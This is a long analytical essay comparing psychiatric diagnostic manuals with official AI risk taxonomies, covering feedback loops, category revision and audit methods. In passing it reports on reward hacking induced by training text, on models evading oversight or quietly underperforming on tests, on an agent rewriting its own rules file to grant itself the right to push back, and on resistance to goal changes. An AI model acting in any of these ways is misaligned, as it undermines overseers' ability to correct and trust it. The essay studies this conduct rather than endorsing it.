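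The anthropologist Mary Douglas pointed out that microbes also respond to classification. When doctors classify a bacterium as dangerous and attack it with antibiotics, resistant strains take over. Hacking replied that microbes do not change because they are aware of how doctors classify them. Douglas's example is at least as useful for AI as Hacking's, because a developer that discards model versions with bad labels and keeps those with good ones will change the next generation, whether or not any model knows its label.

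In *Why Hacking Is Wrong about Human Kinds* (2004), Cooper raises a different objection, that a category can be real despite such feedback. When people learn that they have diabetes and change their diet, their blood sugar improves because of the diagnosis, but the disease is still the same. Looping is therefore likely to matter most for categories that consist mainly of behaviour and have no known cause to keep them stable. Most entries in the official AI lists are of this kind.

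### From a published list to the next model

Patients usually meet a diagnosis after their characters have formed, through a doctor, a friend or a television programme. A language model acquires most of its habits from text, and the text may include the list by which officials will judge it. The loop could run like this:

1. A regulator publishes a category such as "power-seeking", with examples.
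2. Journalists and researchers write about which models show it, often by name.
3. Developers collect text from the web to train their next models, and this material comes with it.
4. The next model learns that AI systems, perhaps including earlier ones with its own name, tend to seek power.
5. Some of this affects how it behaves. Auditors report what they find, and their reports become training text too.

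The fourth and fifth steps need evidence, because a model can learn a description without acting on it. Berglund and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken Out of Context* by training models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always answered in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, but a model later asked to respond as Pangolin could answer an English question in German. This worked only if the training text described the chatbot in many different wordings. An official category is also described in many different wordings once people begin to discuss it.

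*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, reports a similar effect for misbehaviour. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that a program is supposed to pass. Models trained on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it became more prone to it. Further training of the kind companies give their products removed the most severe behaviour.

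The most direct evidence is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Models that saw more text about misaligned AI became more likely to choose misaligned actions. Adding text about AI systems that behave well had a larger effect, cutting the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

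So training a model on text about AI misbehaviour can help to produce that misbehaviour. But these experiments used large amounts of text written for the purpose, and a single official list is a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. The list alone will probably have little effect, though thousands of articles that repeat its categories and apply them to particular models could have more.

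### A model trained to make depressed choices

One recent experiment connects the DSM to the behaviour of language models. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) used a language model to write everyday situations, each with two healthy and two unhealthy responses. The unhealthy responses reflected DSM-5 criteria for major depression or paranoid personality disorder. In one situation, someone is invited to a party, and the depressed response is to stay at home to avoid bringing everyone down.

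They trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on 1,000 such examples for each condition. The models learned to output only the number of an unhealthy response. Other copies learned to pick healthy responses, random ones, or responses that were negative in a general way. Milano and Marocco then gave the models standard questionnaires and measured how much probability they put on answers that indicate depression or paranoia. The results for Qwen were:

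| Training | Depression | Paranoia |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Generally negative choices | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Depressed choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |

The training also affected how the models finished sentences. After "I feel", the most likely next word was "grateful" for the healthy Llama model and "tired" for the depressed one.

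These results are good evidence that training on a narrow set of choices can spread to other tasks, and that the result depends on which choices the developer rewards. Training for general negativity raised both the depression and paranoia scores, while the depressed and paranoid models each scored high mainly on their own condition. But the DSM criteria added little to the depression score, which was 0.88 with the criteria and 0.82 with general negativity.

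The experiment rewarded models for making unhealthy choices and did not train them on the DSM's text. This is much closer to drilling someone in a habit than to giving them a book about it, so the experiment does not show that a model becomes depressed by reading the manual. No clinician checked the training examples, and nobody has validated the questionnaires for AI. The questionnaires also cover many of the same symptoms as the training examples, so some carry-over was to be expected.

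An AI taxonomy's definition of manipulation is less likely to teach a model to manipulate people than a thousand sample conversations in which a model does so. Regulators can publish the definition and a few examples, and keep large collections of conversations off the open web. They can also put a distinctive string of characters in test files so that developers can find those files and remove them before training, although this depends on the developers' cooperation.

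### When public criteria improve behaviour

Secrecy has drawbacks too, because developers cannot meet a standard they have not seen. Preparing for a test is also harmless, or even desirable, if the only practical way to pass is to get better at the real task. For example, a learner who practises parallel parking for a driving test can park afterwards.

Car safety testing shows both the benefit and its limits. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier and publishing the results. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. A car can't pass a crash test by only appearing safe, so the improvement for drivers was real. In 2016 the institute ran the same kind of crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating on that side. Some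 manufacturers had improved what the public test measured and left the other side weaker. The institute responded by adding a passenger-side test.

Silverman and Skinner report that hospitals' upcoding of pneumonia dropped significantly after 1996, following lawsuits and bad publicity. Public coding rules probably helped, since investigators could compare a hospital's bills with its patients' records and with the published definition. If the definition had been secret or vague, a hospital could more easily have blamed a misunderstanding.

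Regulators may even be able to make use of the training-data loop. Tice and colleagues got their largest effect from descriptions of good behaviour, whereas most official lists consist of faults. A regulator could pair each fault with a description of what a good model does in the same situation. The entry on deception, for example, could explain how a model should tell a customer that it has deleted the wrong files. These descriptions would take little work to add, and would help developers and auditors even if they had no effect on training.

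### Where each response should appear

Favourable labelling should be most common where developers classify their own incidents. Independent reviewers could label the records behind the first hundred incident reports filed under an official list, without seeing the developers' labels. If developers chose a milder label than the reviewers no more often than a harsher one, there would be little reason to worry about favourable labelling.

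Scores on public tests should rise faster than behaviour improves, especially if the test relies on one known judge. To check this, a regulator could write two sets of questions to the same specification, publish one and keep the other secret, then test new models on both for two years, using several judges. A gap of less than two percentage points between the public and secret scores would count against the prediction. The regulator would also need to check unobtrusively whether the models behave as well in ordinary use, because a model that recognises any test could score well on both sets.

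The effect of published lists on later models is the hardest to predict. A list alone probably has little effect, and the commentary around it probably has more. A developer could test this by training two small models that differ only in whether their training text includes the official lists and the articles about them. If the two behaved alike after the usual safety training, and the result held for larger models, regulators could publish their categories without worrying about this effect.

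## How classifications are revised, and what each revision breaks

When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added a passenger-side crash test, it caught the manufacturers that had strengthened only the driver's side. But its top award then had an extra requirement, so cars that won it before and after the change had passed different tests. Any official list that stays fixed likewise goes out of date, and people learn to satisfy its wording, but after a revision nobody can simply compare new results with old ones.

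### Why the manuals change so rarely

The main editions of the DSM appeared 16, 12, 14 and 19 years apart. The ICD kept roughly to its ten-year timetable until ICD-9, but ICD-10 came 14 years later and ICD-11 29 years after that.

The psychiatrists Assen Jablensky and Robert Kendell, whose warning Dalal and Sivakumar repeat, say that changing a definition can confuse clinicians, cast doubt on earlier research, and require expensive new interviews and software. They also warn that it risks discrediting classification as a whole.

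Jablensky and Kendell thought that committees should have a prejudice against minor changes because a minor change is about as disruptive as a major one. This is right about retraining and software, since a clinic has to reprint its forms whether one word changes or twenty. It is less convincing about research, where the damage depends on how many patients gain or lose the diagnosis. A small edit can affect more patients than a large one.

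They also expected radical changes to come from the American Psychiatric Association, which has to persuade only its own trustees, rather than from WHO, which has to persuade the representatives of over 200 countries. The number of people who must agree matters, but it doesn't determine how radical a revision will be. For personality disorders, the association's trustees kept the old categories in DSM-5 and put a partly dimensional alternative at the back of the book, while ICD-11 replaced most of its categories with a severity rating and a set of traits.

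### Adopting a new edition

A new edition has no effect until people use it. The United States began coding death certificates under ICD-10 in 1999, but its hospitals kept billing with codes based on ICD-9 until October 2015. In 2009 the government had set them a deadline of October 2013 to switch. It later extended the deadline by a year, and Congress then added another year.

One federal agency compiles the national death statistics, but thousands of hospitals, doctors and insurers had to change their billing on the same day. The American version of ICD-10 also had about 69,000 diagnosis codes, roughly five times as many as the version it replaced. Officials stopped nearly all routine updates to both sets of codes for about five years to give software companies a fixed target, so the old list went further out of date before it was replaced.

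ICD-11 took effect in January 2022. By early 2025, WHO counted more than 130 countries and areas at some stage of adopting it, but only 14 collecting or reporting data with it. Member states had agreed that countries could keep reporting under older revisions for at least five years, and longer if necessary. International health statistics will therefore mix two editions for a long time, and a difference between two countries' figures may come from their using different editions.

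### The merging of the autism diagnoses

DSM-IV had five diagnoses in its autism group: autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder, childhood disintegrative disorder, Rett's disorder and a residual category. DSM-5 put them under one heading, autism spectrum disorder. (Rett's has a known genetic cause, and people with it now get the autism diagnosis only if they also meet the criteria for autism.)

The committee had good reason to make the change, because clinicians could usually tell whether a child belonged in the group but disagreed about which diagnosis to give. Catherine Lord, a committee member, and her colleagues had studied 2,102 young people at 12 university clinics. The mix of diagnoses varied greatly from clinic to clinic, although the young people's scores on standard tests were similar.

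The merger also changed who qualified for a diagnosis. For autistic disorder, DSM-IV required at least six of 12 symptoms, spread over three areas, so 2,027 combinations of symptoms could qualify. DSM-5 requires all three of its social and communication symptoms and at least two of four kinds of repetitive or restricted behaviour, so 11 combinations can qualify.

James McPartland and colleagues at Yale (2012) applied a draft of the new manual's criteria to the records of 657 people whom clinicians had placed in the autism group. Only 61 per cent of them still qualified, and only 25 per cent of those with Asperger's disorder did. The New York Times reported the forecast on its front page, and parents feared that their children would lose services at school.

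Researchers had collected the records in the early 1990s to test DSM-IV. The records often lacked information on symptoms that only DSM-5 counts, such as unusual reactions to sounds or textures, so people who had those symptoms could appear not to have them. Marisela Huerta, Lord and colleagues (2012) used newer and fuller data on 4,453 children and found that 91 per cent still qualified under DSM-5. Lord had helped to write the new criteria, so she had an interest in a reassuring answer, but better records could plausibly explain much of the gap.

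The results of later studies fell between the two forecasts. Kristine Kulage and colleagues at Columbia University (2020) pooled 33 of these studies and estimated that about a fifth of the people who met the old criteria did not meet the new ones. The share was highest in the old residual category, at nearly half.

A note in DSM-5 protected most people who already had a diagnosis. Under it, anyone with a "well-established DSM-IV diagnosis" of autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder or the residual category should receive the new diagnosis. The note was humane and probably necessary, but it can mean that a boy diagnosed in 2012 keeps his diagnosis while his younger sister, assessed in 2014 with the same symptoms, may not get one.

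The protective note also meant that totals alone did not show the effect of the change. For 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) applied both definitions to the records of eight-year-olds. The old definition gave an autism rate only about 4 per cent higher, but the agency's new definition counted children who qualified through an earlier diagnosis. The recorded rate went on rising, from 1 in 59 eight-year-olds in 2014 to 1 in 31 in 2022. The collapse that many people feared did not happen, but the rising total is weak evidence that the new definition excluded nobody, because wider recognition of autism could easily have added more children than the definition removed.

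Merging Asperger's disorder into autism spectrum disorder discarded some information as well. A researcher studying how people with Asperger's fare in later life can't identify new cases from DSM-5 records, which show only the broader diagnosis with notes on severity, language and intellectual ability. Some people had also come to think of the old name as part of who they were.

### A manual with continuous updates

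The next DSM may not have editions in the old sense. In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers by a committee it had set up in 2024. They propose to rename the book the Diagnostic and *Scientific* Manual and to organise each assessment into four parts:

1. Context, such as income, living conditions, other illnesses, daily functioning and quality of life.
2. Biological factors, including any biomarkers (measurable signs such as a blood test or brain scan).
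3. Diagnoses, which a clinician could give at a broad level, such as psychosis, or a specific one, such as schizophrenia.
4. Symptoms that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety.

The committee gives the example of a patient with prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and an alcohol problem. The record would also include her low income and the threat of losing her job, a brain scan showing a strong reaction in the amygdala, and anxiety that spans all three diagnoses.

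The manual would be an online document that the association updates in regular cycles, so it could correct errors sooner. The criteria whose wording helped some American states confine sex offenders dated from 1994. Their editors publicly asked for a correction in 2008, but the association did not reword most of them until DSM-5 came out in 2013. With an online manual, it could have done so within months.

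But if Jablensky and Kendell are right about minor changes, frequent updates would multiply the disruption. Texas law refers to the latest edition of the DSM, so a change made online could affect a hearing the next day. The association could avoid much of this by numbering and dating each version, keeping the old ones available, and releasing changes on one fixed day a year. Including the biological part now is another sensible way to limit disruption. Hardly any biomarkers are ready for routine use, but the manual would have a place for them, so adding one later need not move anything else.

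Critics mostly object to what the plan leaves out. In Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab welcomes much of the plan but calls the lack of a section on psychological factors, such as personality traits and habits of thought, "an inexcusable oversight". He also wants the manual to explain its thresholds. Spitzer reportedly chose five symptoms for depression because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". For prolonged grief, the committee reportedly set a longer minimum duration than the research supported, to avoid a public backlash. Explaining the thresholds would also help with revision, since a later committee can't tell whether a number is out of date without knowing why it was chosen.

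Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026) criticises the plan for a future DSM for largely ignoring whether the diagnoses are valid. *The DSM needs more than revision* warns that further refinement could make the manual more complex without making it more useful. It would keep only broad categories, as a starting point for discussing what the patient needs. In *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?* (2026), Veldmeijer and van Os, a former patient and a psychiatrist, describe how a diagnosis can change a person's sense of identity. This is a drawback of revision for patients that Jablensky and Kendell left off their list.

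In January the association could not say when the new manual would appear, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

### The timetables of the AI lists

An AI taxonomy revised as rarely as the DSM would have to cover dozens of model generations. The EU Code came out in July 2025, and its drafters named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Within about a year, Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.7, among others, and the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5.

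China and the EU both deal with this by putting different parts of their rules on different timetables:

| What changes | Who changes it | Minimum pace |
|---|---|---|
| China: banned keywords | Each company | Weekly |
| China: test questions | Each company | Monthly |
| China: the 31 risks | The state's standards bodies | None set |
| EU: report on a company's most capable models | Each company | Every six months, with exceptions |
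| EU: a company's safety framework | Each company | Reassessed every 12 months |
| EU: the Code, including the ten propensities | The Commission and the signatories | Reviewed every two years |

In its standard, the Standardization Administration of China asks each company to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. At least 200 must cover each of the eight risks to "socialist core values", and at least 100 must cover each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 keywords, and the company chooses the rest. It must update the keywords at least once a week and the questions at least once a month, while the 31 risks could stay the same. The standard doesn't set a minimum size for an update, so adding one word a week might be enough.

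Even changing the questions each month makes results harder to compare. Suppose a model scores 94 per cent in January and 91 in June. It may have become worse, or the June questions may be harder. If the company had kept half of January's questions and the model still scored 94 on those, the new questions would be the more likely cause of the drop. Exam boards use shared questions to compare one year's pupils with another's. The company would have to keep the shared questions out of its training data, or the model might have learned the answers.

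The EU drafters recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates "only in very rare and exceptional cases". They also wanted the AI Office to give continuous guidance between reviews. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) promises a review at least every two years and mentions a possible "streamlined process", but no emergency route. The Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated text, and they can withdraw at any time. If only some sign it, two versions of the Code could be in use at once, as with ICD-10 and ICD-11.

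The European Commission has so far interpreted the Code and begun to enforce the law behind it, without rewriting the text. In September 2026 its main page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, still gave only the July 2025 version. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to read the commitment about who inside a company is responsible for risk. The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter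 #115*.

Under the promised timetable, the first review is due by July 2027. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, so they may finish preparing under one text just as a new one replaces it.

The Code also has something like DSM-5's protective note. A company may skip some of the work on a new model that is as safe as an older "safe reference model" on the same risk. The older model can qualify without having gone through the Code's full assessment if it was on the market before the Code came out and the company knows enough about it. DSM-5's note protected only the person who had the old diagnosis, whereas an old model can become the standard for new ones under the Code, so it is more important to test both the same way.

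### Splitting a category between two models

The Code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that helps a model evade oversight. Suppose officials split this into "misleading users" and "evading oversight", and exclude role-play that the user has asked for. Under the old definition, 6 per cent of an old model's test answers counted as deceptive. Under the new definitions, 3 per cent of its successor's answers count as misleading users and 2 per cent as evading oversight. A buyer might add these up to 5 per cent and conclude the new model is more honest.

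To check this, an auditor can take 2,000 saved answers from the old model and label each one under both sets of rules. This is called double coding. The results might look like this:

| New label | Deceptive under the old rule | Not deceptive under the old rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading users | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Evading oversight | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Neither | 40 | 1,870 | 1,910 |
| Total | 120 | 1,880 | 2,000 |

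Forty of the 120 deceptive answers were role-play and no longer count. Ten answers that the auditors had not previously counted as deceptive now do count, because the new rules cover a model that quietly underperforms in a test. The old model's rate under the new rules was therefore 4.5 per cent (90 out of 2,000). The new model's rate of 5 per cent is slightly higher, though the difference could easily be chance with samples of this size, so the buyer has no evidence of an improvement.

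If officials had split the old category without moving its outer boundary, the buyer could have added the two new figures and subtracted any answers that fit both. Committees that want finer categories should therefore try to divide the old ones exactly, and make any boundary changes separately.

American statisticians used double coding on a much larger scale before they published deaths under ICD-10. They took about 1.85 million deaths from 1996 that already had an ICD-9 code and coded them again under ICD-10. Alzheimer's disease accounted for 55 per cent more deaths under the new rules, and influenza and pneumonia for 30 per cent fewer. Without this comparison, newspapers might have reported the change in coding as a sudden rise in dementia deaths.

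The statisticians could apply their ratios to the national totals because the causes of death change slowly. A regulator should be more careful, because the ratio of new to old, which is 0.75 (90 ÷ 120) in the example, would be much lower for a companion chatbot whose users mostly ask for role-play. Auditors should double-code a sample from each model, or at least from each main kind of use, and use the same judge for both sets of rules so that a change of judge isn't mistaken for a change of definition.

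Labelling old answers under both the old and new rules takes little work if someone has kept the answers. At a minute per label, one person could label 2,000 answers under both sets of rules in about 67 hours. But the European Commission's safety chapter requires companies to include only five random samples from each relevant evaluation in their reports, which is far too few. The AI Office can ask for more, and it should do so before it changes a definition, while companies still have the answers. If a new category concerns something the old tests never tried to provoke, such as collusion between models, saved answers won't help and someone has to run the old model again. A regulator should therefore also require developers to keep their old models.

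Companies can also break comparisons without any official revision. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office has to enforce the law using providers' own definitions, which are hard to compare. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. A provider's definitions can also change from one model to the next. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce discussed clauses that let a company change its safety approach if competitors release more capable but possibly unsafe models. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

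Companies must record how and why they update their frameworks. These records would be much more useful if they included a sample of cases classified under both the old and new versions, which would show how many earlier results would have changed.

### Fast tests and slow categories

Tests for AI will probably change far more often than the categories they measure. A single company can rewrite its test questions in an afternoon, and under China's standard, companies should update theirs at least once a month. Changing a category requires agreement among officials, and in Europe among companies too, and it affects every contract and guideline that uses the old name. A category may therefore keep its name while the behaviour auditors test for under it changes a great deal.

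The American list is the most likely exception, because the White House wrote the list's two principles without a committee and a president could replace them by signing a new order.

Researchers could follow the first ten official lists for five years and record each time officials added, removed, split or redefined a main category, and each time a test had at least a tenth of its questions replaced. The prediction would be wrong if, on most of the lists, categories changed at least half as often as tests.

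## Where the comparison between patients and AI systems fails

Auditors can copy an AI system and rerun it thousands of times, which psychiatrists cannot do with a patient. This and other differences weaken some of the predictions drawn from the DSM and the ICD. But most of those predictions depend on the assumption that the officials, companies and experts who use an AI taxonomy will behave much like the officials, hospitals and experts who used the older classifications, and not on any resemblance between a model and a patient.

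### Copies and experiments

Nobody can copy a depressed man and give one copy a happier childhood to see whether his childhood caused the depression, but an auditor can run this kind of experiment on a chatbot. Suppose she suspects that the line "never disappoint a customer" in the chatbot's instructions makes it lie. She can run 1,000 conversations with the line and 1,000 without it. If the chatbot lies in 6 per cent of conversations with the line and 2 per cent without it, the gap is more than four times its standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

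Animal research shows that experiments on a subject's internal workings can distinguish between theories that predict the same behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recount the history of "learned helplessness". Dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another theory, that passivity is the normal response to prolonged shock and an animal with some control learns to suppress it, predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Researchers separated the two theories only by silencing a region at the front of rats' brains while the rats were turning a wheel to end shocks. A day later these rats were as passive as rats that had never had any control, which supports the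 theory that passivity is the default.

AI researchers can switch off parts of a model far more easily than anyone can switch off parts of a brain. Official AI categories may still group unlike behaviours together at first, but researchers should be able to show this much sooner than psychiatrists could. The slow search for causes under the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) is therefore a poor guide to how long AI researchers will need.

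Outsiders need the developer's permission to experiment on an unreleased model, and copying a model may not be enough to reproduce its behaviour. Jeong describes an agent with a file that set out its personality and rules. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent itself made 12 of the changes. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. The underlying model never changed, so an auditor who copied only the model would have missed the cause. To reproduce the agent's behaviour, she would also need its files, its tools and a record of what it had read.

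### What it would take to call a model depressed

The clinical-style AI manuals rely on the comparison with patients more than the official lists do. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* says that AI can have diseases because it resembles the human brain, and compares a system that maximises its own reward signal to a person with an addiction. Jeong argues more cautiously, claiming only that engineers and doctors face the same kind of problem, not that models are alive or conscious. An engineer cannot simply see why a model makes things up, just as a doctor cannot see a patient's liver and has to work from signs, symptoms and tests.

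Engineers have good reason to borrow medicine's habits, such as careful case records and follow-up, but less reason to borrow its diagnoses, because they can do experiments on AI systems that doctors can't do on patients.

Schulz and Scheuber set out what someone would have to show before treating a state in a machine as a model of a human disorder:

1. Cause: something changed in the machine, and its history caused the change. The best evidence is a comparison with an identical copy that did not have that history.
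2. Alternatives: nothing other than a process shared with people explains the change. For a language model, the main rival explanation is that it is continuing the kind of text it was trained on.
3. Correspondence: the change fits one theory of the human process and does not fit that theory's rivals.

In one experiment, GPT-4 answered an anxiety questionnaire after reading a story about a traumatic event such as a car accident. Its score rose into the range that indicates high anxiety in people, and fell after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person who had read these texts would score. All three predicted the size of both the rise and the fall. We cannot tell from the experiment whether GPT-4 had something like anxiety or wrote what usually follows such a story.

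Of 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or induced comparable states in them, 11 met the cause criterion in full and 25 in part. None of the studies of models trained on text had ruled out that text as the explanation. Three of the 43 tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, without a conclusive result. A language model rated the studies, which might be a concern, but a second model from another company classed 41 of the 43 the same way.

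There is little reason yet to expect a model's "disorder" to have the same causes, course or treatment as the human disorder it is named after. A regulator should not accept a remedy for an AI fault just because something similar helps patients. The predictions about pass marks, wording and lobbying are unaffected, because they do not depend on models resembling people.

### A product with a maker

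Nobody is blamed when a patient is diagnosed with depression, but when an AI product is found to be defective, a company has to fix it. Many patients also want a diagnosis, which is one source of pressure for more diagnoses. That pressure is missing for AI systems because no developer wants its product labelled defective.

A developer can also replace a faulty model for all its customers at once, so a label may be out of date within days and should state the version that the auditors tested. Because a developer can rebuild its model, it can tune the model to a test more easily than a person can adapt to one. This difference strengthens the prediction that scores will rise faster than behaviour improves.

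It isn't always clear who made an AI system. One company may train a model, another may add instructions and tools, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. If the resulting system deceives people, a label attached to the original model may lead readers to blame the wrong company.

Large AI companies also have more power to contest a classification than the people subject to psychiatric ones. Florida applied its strict IQ cut-off for seven years before the Supreme Court struck it down, and those it affected were prisoners facing execution. A large AI company can object to a pass mark while it is still a draft, and pay a statistician to show how often a good model would fail. Regulators will also judge far fewer models than psychiatrists judge patients, so they can examine borderline cases more closely. Both differences weaken the predictions that officials will read descriptive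 wording as a legal test and apply cut-offs without a margin of error. However, developers with these resources are also more likely to shape the taxonomy to suit themselves.

Small developers have fewer lawyers, and companies in China have less freedom to object. Users are in an even weaker position. If officials define manipulation too narrowly, the harm falls on the people whom chatbots manipulate, and like psychiatric patients they are numerous, scattered and rarely present when definitions are decided.

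### Suffering and stigma

Many of the most bitter arguments over the DSM concerned how a label harmed the person who received it. Gay men and women lost jobs and respect partly because psychiatrists called them ill. If a model feels nothing, a label cannot humiliate it, and disputes over this kind of harm have no counterpart in AI.

Whether a model can suffer is contested, and Schulz and Scheuber leave the question open. What models write about themselves does little to settle it. In one of Jeong's examples, a temporary agent created for a single task wrote that it had "genuinely" recognised its own experience in other agents' posts and that it would end once it had reported back. A model trained on fiction and philosophy could write this whether or not it felt anything.

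If models turned out to have interests, some official entries would have to be assessed differently. The EU's list, for example, includes harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals. Officials now need to ask only whether such resistance endangers people, but they would then also have to ask whether the model had a fair reason to resist.

Disputes over values would remain even if AI systems did not suffer, because people can still disagree about what a model should say. A chatbot's answer on Taiwan, for example, can offend or please governments. Users may also feel stigma, since someone who relies on a companion chatbot may take an official finding that it is manipulative as a judgement on their own good sense.

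### The categories nobody fights over

Historians and journalists write about how homosexuality, grief and post-traumatic stress were classified because people fought over it. Even 20 famous disputes would cover only about 5 per cent of the 365 diagnoses in DSM-IV-TR, so a prediction based on these disputes may exaggerate how much trouble a typical category causes.

This selection problem is worse for the evidence on how value judgements and campaigns shape categories. That evidence comes mostly from famous cases, so the predictions based on it deserve less confidence. The problem is smaller for Fabiano and Haslam, who collected 476 comparisons between editions, and for the DSM-5 field trials, which reported on 23 diagnoses, including some on which clinicians agreed well.

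Cause-of-death statistics, the oldest use of the ICD, are a useful check because few people outside public health argue about them. A doctor records the chain of events that led to a death, such as a fall, then a broken hip, then pneumonia. Under WHO's rules, the "underlying cause" is the disease or injury that started the chain, in this case the fall. In Norway, software applies these rules to most certificates, and trained staff review the complicated ones.

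Two official coding offices in Germany chose the same three-character code for only 56 per cent of the 372 deaths they both coded, according to *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* (2010). They agreed on the broad chapter for 78 per cent, with a kappa of 0.69.

Many death certificates are also too vague. Researchers call an entry such as "heart failure" or "unspecified stroke" a "garbage code" because it does not identify a useful underlying cause. Forthun, Ellingsen and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records*, found such codes for 22.6 per cent of 248,225 deaths in Norway. Wealth and good hospitals do not guarantee good records. The share in France is about a third, and *Are cause of death data fit for purpose?* concludes that French and Japanese data seem no more reliable than those of Colombia or Kyrgyzstan.

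Autopsies give a check on accuracy that psychiatry lacks. In 450 autopsies at a Japanese geriatric hospital, the certificate and the pathologist agreed on the underlying cause in 48 per cent of cases, as *Accuracy of Death Certificates and Assessment of Factors for Misclassification* reports. The figure was 81 per cent for cancer, 55 for heart disease and 9 for pneumonia. These patients were old and often had several illnesses, which makes the underlying cause hard to pick out. Agreement was better, at 75 per cent, in *Misclassification of causes of death among a small all-autopsied group*, which covers 268 former nuclear workers but compares only broad chapters of the ICD. Its figures show why such data can still be useful:

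| Cause of death | Certificates | Autopsies | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers and other tumours | 80 | 83 | 72 |
| Circulatory disease | 108 | 121 | 90 |
| Respiratory disease | 26 | 19 | 10 |

In the first row, the certificates wrongly attributed 8 deaths to tumours and attributed 11 tumour deaths to other causes. These errors nearly cancel, so the total is only 3 too low, and a health ministry could rely on it to plan cancer services. The errors for respiratory disease do not cancel, and the certificates overstate the total by more than a third.

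People rarely dispute death statistics, even though the statistics contain many errors. One likely reason is that officials mostly use them as totals, and a wrong code seldom harms anyone. It may also help that there is a single set of rules and that the dead do not change in response to how they are classified.

Hospital billing helps to separate these explanations, because it uses the same ICD as death certificates. Doctors confuse pneumonia with other conditions on both, but the errors on bills shifted towards the better-paid diagnosis once hospitals stood to gain. Death rulings also become contentious when someone may be liable. Tawon Boyd went into cardiac arrest in 2016 while police in Baltimore County were taking him into custody, and died two days later. A decade after his death, Maryland's attorney general declined to reopen the case, according to CBS News' *Maryland AG's office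 declines to reopen Tawon Boyd case*.

This narrows the predictions for AI. A national count of AI incidents could be useful and uncontroversial even if a fifth of the labels were wrong, provided that nobody fined a company on the basis of a single label. Incident forms could also easily prompt developers for more detail when they enter a vague label such as "unreliable performance". Norway's electronic form does this when a doctor enters only a vague diagnosis, and garbage codes were 21 per cent less likely on electronic certificates than on paper ones, after adjusting for age, sex and place of death.

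### Scoring software vulnerabilities

If an AI fault is a product defect, a classification of product defects may be a better guide than the DSM. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws that attackers could exploit. In version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions, such as whether the attacker needs a victim to click on something and how much data could leak. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and 9 or more counts as "critical".

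A descriptive list can evidently become a regulatory test even when it doesn't classify patients, as CVSS has. FIRST, the international body of security teams that maintains CVSS, warns that it measures the severity of software vulnerabilities and not risk, much as the American Psychiatric Association cautions that a diagnosis may not settle a legal question. But *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) points out that government mandates and payment-card rules rely on public severity data.

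People do not score these flaws consistently either. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate common types of flaw. In one, an attacker plants code on a web page that runs in every visitor's browser. The official examples count visiting the page as "user interaction", but only 58 per cent of the raters did, and the measure of agreement was close to zero. Raters also split about 60 to 40 on whether an attack could spread beyond the faulty component, and one of them compared asking ten people about this to tossing ten coins.

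Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68 per cent changed the severity of at least one. Wunder and colleagues had deliberately picked flaws and questions that cause arguments, so typical agreement is probably better. Consulting the official documents helped, but years of experience made no difference. Thirty per cent of the raters had never read the documents, and one admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. Even so, 80 per cent found the system useful.

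Larger records show the same problem. The US government's National Vulnerability Database and the organisations that report software flaws, including vendors, often score the same flaw separately. Zhang and colleagues found conflicting scores for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws (61 per cent). Some conflicts were mistakes, and others arose because the description left out information a rater needed. Sometimes both scores were right. A company that ships Linux with an extra security feature switched on can fairly rate a flaw as less serious than someone who assumes the feature is off.

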